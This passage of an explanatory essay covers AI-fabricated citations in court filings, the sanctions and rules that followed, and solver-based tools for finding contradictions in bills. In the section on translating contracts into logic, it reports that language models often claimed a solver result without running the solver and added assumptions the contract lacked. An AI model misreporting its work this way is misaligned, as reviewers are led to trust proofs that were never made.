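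The other side found fabricated quotations in Rollo's brief, and he filed a corrected one the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that he had deleted quotation marks but kept the false statements of law inside them. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage an organisation on others' behalf almost always share its financial interests. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

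Deleting the marks made the errors harder to find because a text search could no longer expose them. Rollo's side then insisted that the authorities "are real", which did not address the errors.

On 13 November Will fined the lawyer $2,500, which he had to pay himself. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports her ruling that deleting the quotation marks does not fix a passage if its account of the law is still made up. A lawyer who learns of AI errors must go back to the sources. She did not sanction the firm, which had barred unapproved AI tools in 2023, required experienced lawyers to review AI output from July 2025, and trained more than 200 employees.

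The firm's policy protected it from a fine but did not stop the brief from reaching the court, and the man who bypassed the policy had led some of the training. Legal 500 reasonably advises other firms to adopt such policies.

### Certificates and standing orders

A standing order sets a judge's requirements for everyone who files papers in that judge's cases. In May 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued an early and much-discussed one that required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had verified any text it produced.

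By February 2024, about 16% of federal district and magistrate judges had issued an AI order, according to a Law360 report that Paykin cites. Paykin says most of those judges have since withdrawn or narrowed their orders or let them lapse. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Starr's court, proposed a similar certificate but dropped the idea in June 2024. It reminded lawyers of their existing duties and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse a violation.

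The Delaware Court of Chancery has required certificates more selectively. Its *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) applied to a single litigant whose motion had cited false authorities. This approach limits the paperwork to someone who has given the court a reason to require it, but it takes effect only after the first false filing.

A standing order on AI may do little to stop a careless lawyer, as *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* shows. Judge Kai Scott of Pennsylvania had such an order and had already sanctioned a lawyer named Rajan for using made-up cases when he cited another one. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026), Rajan argued that the order didn't clearly call for "human verification only" and that he mostly handled business matters. Scott rejected both excuses. Rajan had been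 a lawyer for nearly 40 years and had by then paid more than $73,000 in sanctions.

The order didn't stop Rajan, but it made his conduct harder to excuse. Failla likewise treated her warnings to Feldman as evidence of bad faith. A certificate may therefore be more useful for proving fault than for preventing errors.

### California's statute and New York's two approaches

California's Senate Bill 574 began in February 2025 as a housing measure. In January 2026, its author, Senator Tom Umberg, replaced the text with rules on AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

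The most demanding rule covers every citation in a court filing. According to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026), an attorney responsible for the filing must have "personally verified" each one. Because the rule includes citations that people found themselves, a judge can enforce it without first establishing that anyone used AI.

Lawyers who use generative AI must also take reasonable steps to verify its output, disclose its use to the court, and keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorised people can access. They may not "delegate the practice of law" to AI. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers' Use Of Generative AI* (2026) points out that the California statute defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law", so it is unclear how much drafting a lawyer can hand over.

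An earlier version of the bill said "personally read and verified", a phrase from a 2025 California decision, *Noland v. Land of the Free*. The Assembly removed "read" in August, so a lawyer could now argue that looking up a case's name and number is enough. According to Mondaq, reasonable verification of AI output may also require confirming that the case is still good law and supports the claim. Rollo's corrected brief shows why this would be the better reading.

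The bill also seems to contain a reference error. California's existing sanctions statute protects clients from fines when their lawyers violate "paragraph (2)", the duty to make only legally warranted arguments. The bill gives that number to the new citation rule but doesn't update the reference. Shortly before the final vote, ComplexDiscovery noted in *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* that, if courts applied the text literally, clients would lose their protection against fines for unwarranted arguments and be protected against fines for unverified citations instead. Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026), which describes the version sent to the governor, applies the client protection to the citation rule, so the error probably remained in that version.

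New York's legislature and its courts have moved in opposite directions. Assembly Bill 8546, introduced in May 2025, would require any court paper drafted with the help of generative AI to include a separate affidavit disclosing the AI use and certifying that a human had reviewed the source material and verified the AI content. The proposal passed neither house in 2025. Senators voted 19 to 0 for a companion bill in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to requiring disclosure of use of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), but the proposal was still not law when Paykin analysed it in July.

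The court system issued an interim AI policy for judges and staff in October 2025. It said that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use, because their duty to file accurate papers doesn't depend on the tools they use. A statewide court rule, Part 161, followed on 1 June 2026.

| | California SB 574 | New York A.8546 | New York Part 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | Not enacted as of July 2026 | In force since 1 June 2026 |
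| Required check | A responsible attorney verifies every citation | A human verifies the AI content | The attorney ensures that the paper contains no fabricated material |
| Disclosure of AI use | To the court, for all documents submitted | Affidavit with each AI-assisted paper | None, unless an individual judge requires it |

Paykin's main objection to A.8546 is that it defines generative AI broadly enough to include translation software, grammar suggestions and the program that makes a scanned exhibit searchable. The bill's incentives are also odd, because lawyers who disclose would be more exposed to punishment than those who don't. A lawyer who knowingly signs a false affidavit risks prosecution for perjury, but the bill sets no penalty for leaving the affidavit out.

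### Errors in judges' own rulings

Rule 11 applies to people who file court papers, not to judges. In October 2025 two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft rulings that contained errors. Rumberger | Kirk's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Proceedings Underscore Need for Strong Protocols* summarises their letters, which Senator Chuck Grassley released. One judge's law school intern had used ChatGPT to research a securities case, and the published opinion cited statements and case law that did not exist. The other judge's law clerk had used Perplexity to draft an order from the case file, and the draft was posted on the public docket before its review was finished. Lawyers in both cases pointed out the errors. The judges withdrew and replaced the rulings and wrote AI policies for their staff.

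False citations can also pass from a party to a judge. An Indian tax tribunal issued an order that cited non-existent precedents and withdrew it within a week. The tribunal appeared to have copied the citations from the government lawyer's AI-written submission, according to *Citing the Unseen* (2026), a preprint on courts' responses to AI errors. A legislative committee that copies a sponsor's memo into its report could similarly repeat invented studies.

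Litigants have few ways to make a judge verify anything. They can appeal or complain to a disciplinary body, but in August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed a lawsuit accusing a state judge of letting AI decide a case. The court ruled that the judge was immune, without examining whether the accusation was true. A June version of California's bill would have required judges to disclose whether anyone who helped with a ruling had relied on AI. Legislators replaced that requirement with one telling the courts' governing council to revisit its own guidance.

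### Whether the rules reduce errors

A count of discovered fake citations can't show whether these rules work, because it also depends on how many people use AI and how carefully others read their filings. A better test would be to sample filings from before and after a rule took effect, check every citation, and compare the change in the share that are fake with the change in a state without the rule.

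California's start date makes such a test possible. If 2% of filings contained an invented case and the law halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 filings from before the start date and 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. These rates are hypothetical, and lower ones would require larger samples.

The published cases mostly show who gets caught. By late 2025, people representing themselves accounted for about 50% of the incidents in *Citing the Unseen* and lawyers for about 43%. Roughly 90% of incidents led to no formal professional sanction. This figure makes the response look more lenient than it was, because about half of the people involved had no licence to lose and many judges struck out the material or issued a warning.

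Kumar, Rajan and Feldman all repeated their errors after someone confronted them. Their cases are weak evidence that penalties don't deter lawyers, because lawyers who heed a warning don't become the subject of a second ruling.

Detection depends heavily on the opponent. Opposing lawyers found the errors in *Bunce* and the Delaware case, and a co-defendant's lawyer found them in *Flycatcher*. In August 2026, an Arizona appeals court struck an apparently false quotation but imposed no penalty, partly because opposing counsel had said nothing about other citations. The court didn't say whether AI had produced the quotation. A lawyer whose opponent is overworked or unrepresented is probably less likely to be caught.

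Critics argue that the new rules add expense when the old ones are sufficient. Foundation for American Innovation's *Process over Product* (2026) objects that requiring personal verification stops firms from leaving citation checks to paralegals. Senior lawyers in California often charge $1,000 an hour or more. If each citation takes ten minutes to check, a brief with 60 citations costs $10,000 to check at that rate, compared with $2,000 at an assumed paralegal rate of $200 an hour. The article favours keeping the existing approach, under which judges penalise false briefs and firms decide how to avoid filing them.

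A paralegal can check as well as a partner whether a cited decision exists and is quoted accurately, but judging whether it supports the argument may require the person making that argument. A lawyer could delegate the lookups and personally read the few decisions that the outcome depends on, but California's rule covers every citation equally.

Disclosure is harder to defend as a way of catching errors, because a statement that AI helped with a brief doesn't show which citations, if any, are wrong.

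### What would carry over to bills and regulations

Rule 11 relies on a signature, an opponent with a reason to check the filing, and a judge who can impose a penalty. Bills usually have a named sponsor, but the sponsor doesn't certify that the cited statutes exist. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative acts. A bill's opponents read it for policy. They gain little from pointing out that clause 1 of the specimen bill cites a repealed section, and some might prefer that the error keep the tax credit from working.

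Regulations are closer to court filings, because the public can comment on a proposed rule and people harmed by the final rule can challenge it. The organisations that sued the US health department in 2026 had a strong reason to look up its seven studies. But this kind of check often comes late, and only if a rule harms someone who can afford a lawyer.

Mistakes in bills are also harder to undo than mistakes in briefs. A judge can strike a false brief, but a wrong reference in an enacted bill becomes part of the law, as may have happened with California's paragraph (2). Both kinds of mistake can harm people who didn't make them. Affable lost its case because of its lawyer's errors, and a staffer's error could cause a clinic to lose $20,000 a year.

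The court rules would apply in different ways to the specimen bill's reference to section 12 of the Employment Act, which is no longer in force. New York's ban on fabricated statutes might not cover the reference, because section 12 once existed. An affidavit like the one in A.8546 might not help either, since a staffer could honestly sign it after reading an old copy of the Act. A duty to verify each citation personally would catch the mistake only if it included checking that the section was still in force.

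A legislature could therefore ask the sponsor's office for a record more specific than a signature, listing who opened the source for each citation, the date and the version. If AI helped with the draft, a log would show the prompts and later edits. Based on Will's questions to Rollo, the office could also record what instructions the citation checkers received and whether a lawyer read the cited texts.

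Legislatures can't easily fine a member for a bad citation, but they could refuse to schedule a hearing until the record is complete. Committee staff could open a few of the listed sources, and send the bill back if one was wrong, to discourage offices from filling in the record without checking them.

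## Checking that a text does not contradict itself

A bill can cite every source correctly and still be impossible to obey. Clause 3 of the specimen bill gives a clinic 30 days to submit a report, but an auditor may not issue the accompanying certificate before day 45. Anyone who reads the two sentences together can see the conflict, but in a 1,000-page bill they might be hundreds of pages apart.

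### Terms, references and numbering

Some checks are almost entirely mechanical, so it makes sense to run them first. A program can list every term that a bill defines and count how often the rest of the text uses it. In the specimen bill, it would find the unused definition of "State" and the undefined terms "Secretary" and "auditor".

Checking that a term keeps the same meaning throughout takes a little reading, because a person has to compare the sentences that use it, even if a program puts them side by side. The "year" in clause 2 is presumably a tax year, but clause 3 might mean a calendar year. If so, a clinic whose tax year ends in June can't be sure when its 30 days begin.

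A program can also follow each internal reference to its target. It will always catch a reference to paragraph (4) of a rule that has only three paragraphs, but it may miss a reference to the wrong paragraph. The outdated reference to "paragraph (2)" in California's new AI law for lawyers seems to be an example. That paragraph exists, so a test that only looks for missing targets would not flag it. A better test lists every provision that the bill renumbers or replaces, and every reference to the old number, for a person to check.

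These checks need a file that marks where each provision begins and ends. Plain text doesn't mark "(2)" as the start of a provision. The US House uses XML, a format that labels each piece of text as a section, subsection or paragraph and records which one contains which. A program can use this structure to follow a citation to the exact paragraph. If the database also keeps dated versions, the program can fetch the wording in force on a particular day.

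### Testing whether an amendment fits

A House rule from 1929 requires committees to show how the bills they approve would change existing law. On a large bill, committee experts could spend weeks applying thousands of amendments by hand. *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) describes the software that now does much of this work.

In one example, a bill strikes the word "or" at the end of a subparagraph in title 18 of the United States Code. The program looks for the phrase "is amended" and treats the words before it as an address and the words after it as an edit. It fetches the provision at that address and checks whether the subparagraph ends with "or". If it does, the program deletes the word in a separate copy of the law; otherwise it reports an error. An instruction to strike "President" triggers a warning or an error if the word occurs more than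 once, unless the bill says "each place it appears".

The program uses a fixed grammar instead of a language model, which is practical because drafters often repeat themselves. In federal bills, 130 words covered 97.3% of 284,094 amending phrases. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz then ran the program on the bills of the 117th Congress (2021 and 2022).

| Result | Amendments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program made the change | 134,254 | 69.1% |
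| Program could not find the cited law | 23,976 | 12.3% |
| Text of the law did not fit the instruction | 21,905 | 11.3% |
| Grammar did not cover the wording | 10,670 | 5.5% |
| Not explained | 3,346 | 1.7% |

Drafting errors are most likely to appear among the 11.3%, since a typo in the bill or a conflict with another amendment can make an instruction fail. But faulty data can too, and Mador-Haim and Hershowitz don't say how often each happens, so we can't calculate what share of these failures come from drafting errors. No single code contains all federal law, and most of the missing citations were due to Acts that the database lacked. Nearly all of these bills predate ChatGPT, so the table is no guide to AI drafts.

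The software is part of the House's Comparative Print Suite, which all House staff can also use to compare two versions of a bill, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026). More than 400 House staff have taken an online course that lets them see how a bill changes current law. More than 70 staff from Senate offices have the same access under a pilot programme.

According to The Next Web, Hershowitz told Politico that the Suite has "no hallucinations", because it returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. The claim is fair in that the program can't invent a statute, but it can still carry out a mistaken instruction. Suppose a bill should strike "or" from subparagraph (C) but names subparagraph (B), which also ends with "or". The program finds the word in (B) and makes the wrong change, and only someone who reads the comparison can notice.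 The specimen bill wouldn't produce a comparison at all, because it doesn't amend any existing Act.

### Clause 3 as arithmetic

To find the conflict in clause 3, a computer needs a version of the clause that it can calculate with. Producing one is called formalisation, and it begins with choosing the rules to test, in this case the two sentences of clause 3. Let $r$ be the day on which the clinic submits its report and $c$ the day on which the auditor issues the certificate, both counted from the end of the year. The clause then becomes

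$$r \le 30, \qquad c \ge 45, \qquad c \le r$$

The first two conditions are the deadlines in the text. The third comes from the word "attach", since a clinic can't attach a certificate that doesn't exist yet.

The reviewer gives these conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all of them or proves that there are none. Z3 is a widely used example. In this case it would find none, because together the conditions require

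$$45 \le c \le r \le 30$$

and 45 is greater than 30. No clinic can obey clause 3. A solver can also list the conditions that clash, which tells the reviewer of a long bill which clauses to reread.

When a solution exists, the solver returns an example, and an odd example can expose a gap in the translation. If the reviewer forgot the third condition, the solver might return $r = 10$ and $c = 50$, which would mean that a clinic submits its report on day 10 with a certificate from day 50.

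A solver can also test a promise about the bill. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains the usual method, which is to search for a case in which the promise fails; if none exists, the promise holds. Suppose the sponsor moves the report's deadline to day 60 and promises clinics that they will be on time if the auditor signs within three weeks of the first permitted day. The solver searches for a certificate dated between day 45 and day 66 but after day 60, and returns $c = 61$. Given this counterexample, the sponsor should withdraw the promise or extend the deadline again.

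Consistency is a low standard, though. If the sponsor moved the deadline only to day 45, the solver would no longer find a contradiction, but every clinic in the country would have to get its certificate and submit its report on the same day.

The reviewer also has to give the solver the assumption that a clinic exists. Clause 3 only imposes duties on clinics and auditors, so it is satisfied if there are none, and without that assumption the solver would find the bill consistent for that reason alone. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had language models translate contracts into logic and explicitly prohibited this kind of empty solution.

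Even this short proof depends on how one reads the clause, which doesn't say that the certificate must cover the same year as the report. A clinic could meet both deadlines by attaching last year's certificate, which its auditor might have issued 320 days before the end of this year. The sponsor almost certainly didn't intend this reading, but a judge reluctant to hold that the legislature demanded the impossible might be tempted to adopt it.

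### General rules and exceptions

Tax and benefit laws are harder to translate because they usually state a general rule first and make exceptions to it later. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) uses a simplified income tax as an example. The general rate is 20%, but households that earn no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. In ordinary logic, these rules contradict each other if any household earns $10,000 or less, because its rate is then both 20% and 10%. A solver that interpreted statutes this way would report a false contradiction at almost every exception.

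*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language that can detect conflicts between exceptions in a law. The programmer marks each exception and writes it next to the paragraph of law it comes from. If one exception applies, it overrides the general rule. If two apply and the law doesn't rank them, the program reports a conflict. Suppose a family with three children and an income of $9,000 would owe $900 under one exception and $1,350 under another. An ordinary program might use whichever exception the programmer had put first, without reporting the conflict.

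The researchers used Catala to translate the rules for French family benefits, which take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. In their tests, the results matched the official online simulator. The simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers read the code behind it, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca. They found that the law was consistent, but OpenFisca's programmers had missed an exception to an income cap on the benefits, which doesn't apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. The programmers corrected the error after the researchers reported it.

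Goutagny and colleagues built a tool that can also find conflicts in the law itself. It runs a Catala program on an invented household and records every condition that affected the result. It then uses a solver to find another household that would change one of those conditions, and repeats this until it finds no new paths through the program. For French housing benefits, it generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours. It usually picks round sums of money, because lawyers have to recalculate the cases by hand.

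The search found one conflict. The housing benefit has one rule for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to someone who shares a rented bedroom with a roommate. Merigoux had already found this conflict while translating the law by hand. The authorities considered the case unlikely and didn't say which rule applies.

To measure the tool's recall, Goutagny and colleagues planted 20 faults in the Catala program, for example by deleting an exception, and the tool found all 20. This is an excellent result, but the test doesn't measure whether the program matches the law. The translators could have misread a rule and still written a consistent version of it.

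### "Whichever is applicable"

Catala's developers worked with lawyers to translate the law by hand, which is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which a lawyer who worked with them described as one of the hardest sections in the tax code. Language models could make this much faster. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) tried them on the same section in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*.

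Section 121 lets people who sell their main home keep up to $250,000 of the profit tax-free, or $500,000 for many married couples, if they owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. People who sell early because of a new job, for example, get a proportionally lower limit. To calculate it, they reduce the individual or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable". The law doesn't specify which limit applies when only one spouse has lived there long enough.

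In the test case, a husband has owned and lived in the house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and they sell the house a year later because her workplace changes. He meets the two-year test, but she has only 12 of the required 24 months. The law also doesn't specify how to combine their two periods if the joint limit applies.

| Reading | Calculation | Tax-free profit |
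|---|---|---|
| Separate limits, added together | $250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) | $375,000 |
| Joint limit, shorter period | 12/24 × $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Joint limit, average period | 18/24 × $500,000 | $375,000 |
| Joint limit, longer period | 24/24 × $500,000 | $500,000 |

The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified this conflict, and Yadamsuren and colleagues follow her in calling it an inconsistency. It could equally be called an ambiguity, because averaging the two periods removes the conflict. A tax regulation has since resolved it by adding the spouses' separate limits together, so the couple can keep $375,000 tax-free.

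The researchers first gave GPT-4o three prompts asking it to find the problem. It succeeded only with the prompt that quoted the words "whichever is applicable" and said they seemed inconsistent. The researchers then repeated the test with a translation of the section into Prolog, a programming language for deriving conclusions from facts and rules. GPT-4o again succeeded with only one prompt, and its explanation was worse because it left out one of the three relevant provisions. The researchers ran each prompt only once in the main test, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so these results are weak evidence about what a current model would find.

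Running the Prolog program by itself worked much better, but only after repairs. The first translation was written with GPT-4o's help. GPT-5 compared it with code Lawsky had published and found four errors in the translation. GPT-5 also has stronger successors.

- It contained only one of the two competing readings.
- It ignored two of the three periods that the law says to compare.
- It reduced the limit even for couples who met the full two-year test.
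- It let one spouse's history in the house count for both.

The first error alone made the inconsistency impossible to find, because the program had nothing to compare. The repaired version always found it, but only because Lawsky had already worked out both readings. Yadamsuren and colleagues describe finding unknown inconsistencies as future work.

The program did show that the readings give different limits if one spouse last used the tax exemption between 1 and 23 months before the sale and the couple otherwise qualify. At one month, the separate limits add up to $260,417, while the joint limit based on the shorter period is $20,833. From 24 months on, all the readings agree. A legislator could use a table of these results to decide whether the ambiguity is worth fixing.

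### Checking the translation

A solver's proof applies to the law only if the translation is accurate, and a quick read by a lawyer may not be enough to check that. Merigoux and colleagues planted an error in part of their Catala version of section 121, changing "at most" to "at least", and showed it to 18 French law students. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The students were new to both programming and American tax law, so experts would probably do better.

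Another way is to compare the program's results with known answers. France calculates income tax with software written in an old in-house language. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes Mlang, a modern replacement that researchers built for that language's compiler. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Mlang passes all 476 usable test cases that the tax authority's lawyers wrote for 2018. That is strong evidence that Mlang applies the law as the tax authority does. But if the authority has misread a provision, a program with the same misreading will pass its tests. A newly drafted bill also has no official answers to compare against.

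Wang and colleagues tested how well language models translate clauses from real confidentiality agreements into logic. Each model received a clause and a statement and translated both. The solver Z3 then determined whether the statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. Since a solver follows the logic exactly, most wrong answers should come from the translation. They also recorded the answers the models themselves gave when told to run the solver on the same logic.

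| Model | Correct answers from the solver | Correct answers from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.3% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% | 58.6% |

Always answering "neither" would have been right 48% of the time, so three of the five models' translations were useless or nearly useless. Much stronger models are now available. Every model scored higher in the right-hand column, but that doesn't justify skipping the solver. The models often reported an answer without running the solver, and they filled gaps in the logic with assumptions the contract didn't contain. A reviewer who received such an answer would think a solver had proved it.

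*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a method that needs no answer key. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver compares the two logical versions. If they differ, the meaning changed during translation, and a model tries to find and repair the faulty step.

The researchers tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both of which now have stronger successors. After repairs, the rules that still failed the comparison had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. These figures are estimates, because a separate language model measured the change by comparing the original English with the English produced from the logic.

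Passing the comparison doesn't guarantee that the translation is right. Suppose a model wrongly turns "within 30 days" into $r \ge 30$. It could then correctly translate this into English as "on or after day 30" and back into $r \ge 30$. The two logical versions would match even though both are wrong.

Comparing several independent translations helps catch such mistakes. *Closing the Loop* reports that researchers outside law reached 99% soundness by comparing several translations from language models. It's unclear how well this would work for statutes, which different models may misread in the same way. Nobody seems to have published the share of clauses in real bills that current models translate faithfully.

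A reviewer should trust a solver more when it finds a contradiction than when it finds none. If the solver flags two sentences as contradictory, a person can reread them in a few minutes and dismiss a false alarm. But to be sure of a result that a 200-page bill is consistent, the reviewer would have to check the bill's entire translation into formal logic.

### Words and assumptions that resist translation

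Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala for laws that amount to a calculation, such as those on taxes, pensions and family benefits. Many other laws use words that legal philosophers call open-textured, such as "reasonable", whose meaning depends on the circumstances of each case. A translator can turn such a word into a question for the user, such as "Was the delay reasonable?", and the solver can then check the rules under each answer.

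A consistency check leaves out the part that people are likely to argue about. Porto Alegre's ordinance on stolen water meters lets the water department charge a user who neglected "adequate" security. The rule is consistent and easy to translate into logic, but a solver can't determine whether a low fence is adequate.

Vague wording can hide a contradiction. Suppose clause 3 of the specimen bill required the report "within a reasonable time" instead of within 30 days. A solver would find no conflict, because a reasonable time could end after day 45, even though clinics would know less about their deadline.

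Unstated assumptions cause problems even in precise laws. Goutagny and colleagues' tool generated some households that were in both an overseas territory and housing zone 3, although as far as the researchers know, all those territories are in zone 2. A French housing lawyer would have dismissed these cases at once, but nobody had put the territories' zone into the program. Similarly, Section 121 doesn't specify whether to measure the two years in days, months or years, so Lawsky's code tries all three. Some missing rules may be in other statutes, which a solver can't take into account unless someone adds them.

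People often supply such assumptions without noticing. One contract in Wang and colleagues' test lets a company use confidential information only for the purpose for which the company received it. This limits the company to purposes stated in the contract only if the contract states that purpose, and a reader can easily assume that it does. When the researchers reviewed the existing answer key using strict logic, they moved 71 statements from "follows" to "neither". Even then, their two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

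A drafting office that uses a solver should therefore ask for a list of every assumption that the translation adds to the text. For clause 3, the assumptions would be that at least one clinic exists, that the certificate covers the same year as the report, and that a clinic can't attach a certificate before the auditor issues it. The sponsor's staff could confirm all three in a minute without reading any logic.

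## Checking a draft against existing law

A solver can compare a bill only with laws that someone has translated for it, so a reviewer checking the specimen bill against existing law has to find that law first. The comparison then involves three questions, and a "yes" has different consequences for each.

| Question | Text to compare | What a court does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the draft conflict with another law of the same rank? | Other Acts, or other regulations | Reconciles the two if it can, and otherwise usually applies the later one |
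| Does it exceed the power under which an official makes it? | The Act that grants the power | Can set the regulation aside |
| Does it breach higher law? | The constitution, some treaties and, for a state or city, federal law | Can refuse to apply it in the US, but can't strike down an Act of Parliament in Britain |

### Two Acts that disagree

To check a draft against other Acts, the reviewer lists everything the draft requires, forbids, permits or pays for. For each item, the reviewer looks for existing provisions about the same people and asks whether anyone could obey or apply both the item and those provisions.

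Suppose an older (and equally fictional) Rural Health Act gives remote clinics a credit of $10,000 a year "in place of any other credit". Clause 2 of the specimen bill gives every clinic $20,000 and doesn't mention the older Act. If the bill passes, a court could hold that it repeals the older rule where the two conflict, which lawyers call implied repeal. Remote clinics would then get $20,000. But courts also presume that a general law doesn't repeal an earlier, more specific one, in which case remote clinics would still get $10,000. A reviewer can find both provisions by searching, but still has to predict which rule a judge would apply.

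American courts are reluctant to find that a new law repeals an older one by implication. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. Congress had kept funding the dam after passing that Act, but the Court refused to treat the later spending laws as an exception, and Congress then passed an explicit one. In 2007, however, the Court held that securities law had implicitly displaced older antitrust law for certain claims about the sale of new shares. British courts accept implied repeal more readily for ordinary Acts, but they require very clear words to repeal Acts they regard as constitutional, such as the Human Rights Act.

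A drafter can prevent the dispute by stating which Act prevails. The phrase "notwithstanding any other law" usually does this, but readers still have to work out which laws it overrides. Amending the Rural Health Act by name is better, but the drafter can do that only if someone has found the Act.

### Whether a regulation stays within its power

For a regulation, the reviewer starts with the provision that grants the power to make it and notes who may use that power, for what purpose and after what procedure. The reviewer then goes through the draft and writes beside each paragraph the words that authorise it. If a paragraph has nothing beside it, the agency must find another power that authorises it or delete the paragraph.

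Suppose the specimen bill let the Secretary "prescribe the form of the report" that clinics submit. A regulation under that power could clearly require a particular spreadsheet, but clearly could not cap the clinics' prices. Requiring a column for patients' ages is a harder case, because the column could be part of the report's form or an addition to its content. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to settle such questions using independent judgement, so an agency can no longer win just by showing that the statute is ambiguous and its reading is reasonable.

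### Higher law

A reviewer can look up which laws outrank a draft, but the ranking varies by country. In the United States, a treaty has the same rank as a federal statute, so a later statute can override it, although courts try to read the two as compatible. Courts cannot enforce some treaties until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A British court can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but the Act remains in force.

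City and state laws must comply with the most layers of higher law. For example, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) say in *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* that a San Francisco rule requiring anyone working on a public works contract to be a citizen "likely violates" a federal ban on citizenship discrimination. The word "likely" is sensible because finding the two texts doesn't show how a court would apply any exceptions.

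If the specimen bill's sponsor limited the credit to clinics in the 50 states, someone might object that this denies other Americans equal treatment. In 2022 the Supreme Court let Congress exclude residents of Puerto Rico from a federal benefit, largely because most of them pay no federal income tax. The ruling would help the sponsor defend excluding Puerto Rico, but its reasoning fits Washington DC less well because residents there do pay that tax.

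### How complete a search can be

All of these checks depend on the search that precedes them. A reviewer who searches only statutes may miss a regulation that defines "remote" or a court decision that limits "any other credit" to state credits. A report of "no conflicts found" should therefore list the collections searched and their dates.

The best evidence on exhaustive search comes from RegLab, a Stanford research group that built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to conduct statutory surveys. A statutory survey collects every provision that fits a description, such as every law that creates a crime. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) explains how STARA works. The system first splits a legal code into small pieces and attaches the headings, definitions and opening words needed to understand each one. A keyword filter then picks out several thousand candidates,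 and a language model decides whether each one fits. The model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and much stronger models have since appeared.

Surani and colleagues tested the system on surveys that people had already attempted.

| Survey | On the existing list | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
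| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The most impressive result is that STARA found provisions missing from earlier lists. The earlier list of federal crimes, for example, came from a search for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", which misses any crime that Congress worded differently. In a separate trial, two San Francisco employees searched their part of the code by hand for about two hours. One found 21 of the 35 known commissions in it and the other found 30. STARA searched the whole code and nearly 16,000 resolutions in 20 minutes.

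The percentages are less certain than they look. Precision was estimated from samples of 50 results, so 98% means that 49 were right, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 89%. Recall is the share of the *existing* list that STARA found. If people and STARA both miss a provision because its wording is unusual, recall doesn't fall. Surani and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since people and STARA both rely on keywords.

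In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) gave STARA a harder test of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states. The answers came from a survey that takes US Labor Department lawyers more than six months to compile. STARA agreed with the lawyers 83% of the time. The researchers then checked its 181 apparent false alarms and found that 135 were real provisions the lawyers had omitted, which raised its accuracy to 92%. Two commercial tools, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI, scored 64% and 58%. Those scores are more fairly compared with STARA's 83% than with its 92%, because the researchers, some of whom had helped to build STARA, didn't fully recheck the commercial tools' answers.

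The remaining mistakes show what to watch for when checking a bill. STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules that some states had set by regulation. It missed other provisions because the keyword filter removed them before the model could read them. It also reported a Michigan formula that is still printed in the legal code but applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. It misread another Michigan law, which lets agencies share information about food stamps, as permission to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits.

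A survey is also only part of a conflict check, because it covers only what somebody has thought to ask about. A reviewer of the specimen bill would have to request separate surveys of tax credits, clinic reports and auditors' duties. STARA was much better at finding laws than at describing them. In a sample of the federal crimes it found, it gave the offence, its seriousness and the penalty completely and correctly for only 76%. Stanford RegLab's *STARA Datasets* advises users to check important details against the statutes.

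### From a list of duties to a list of repeals

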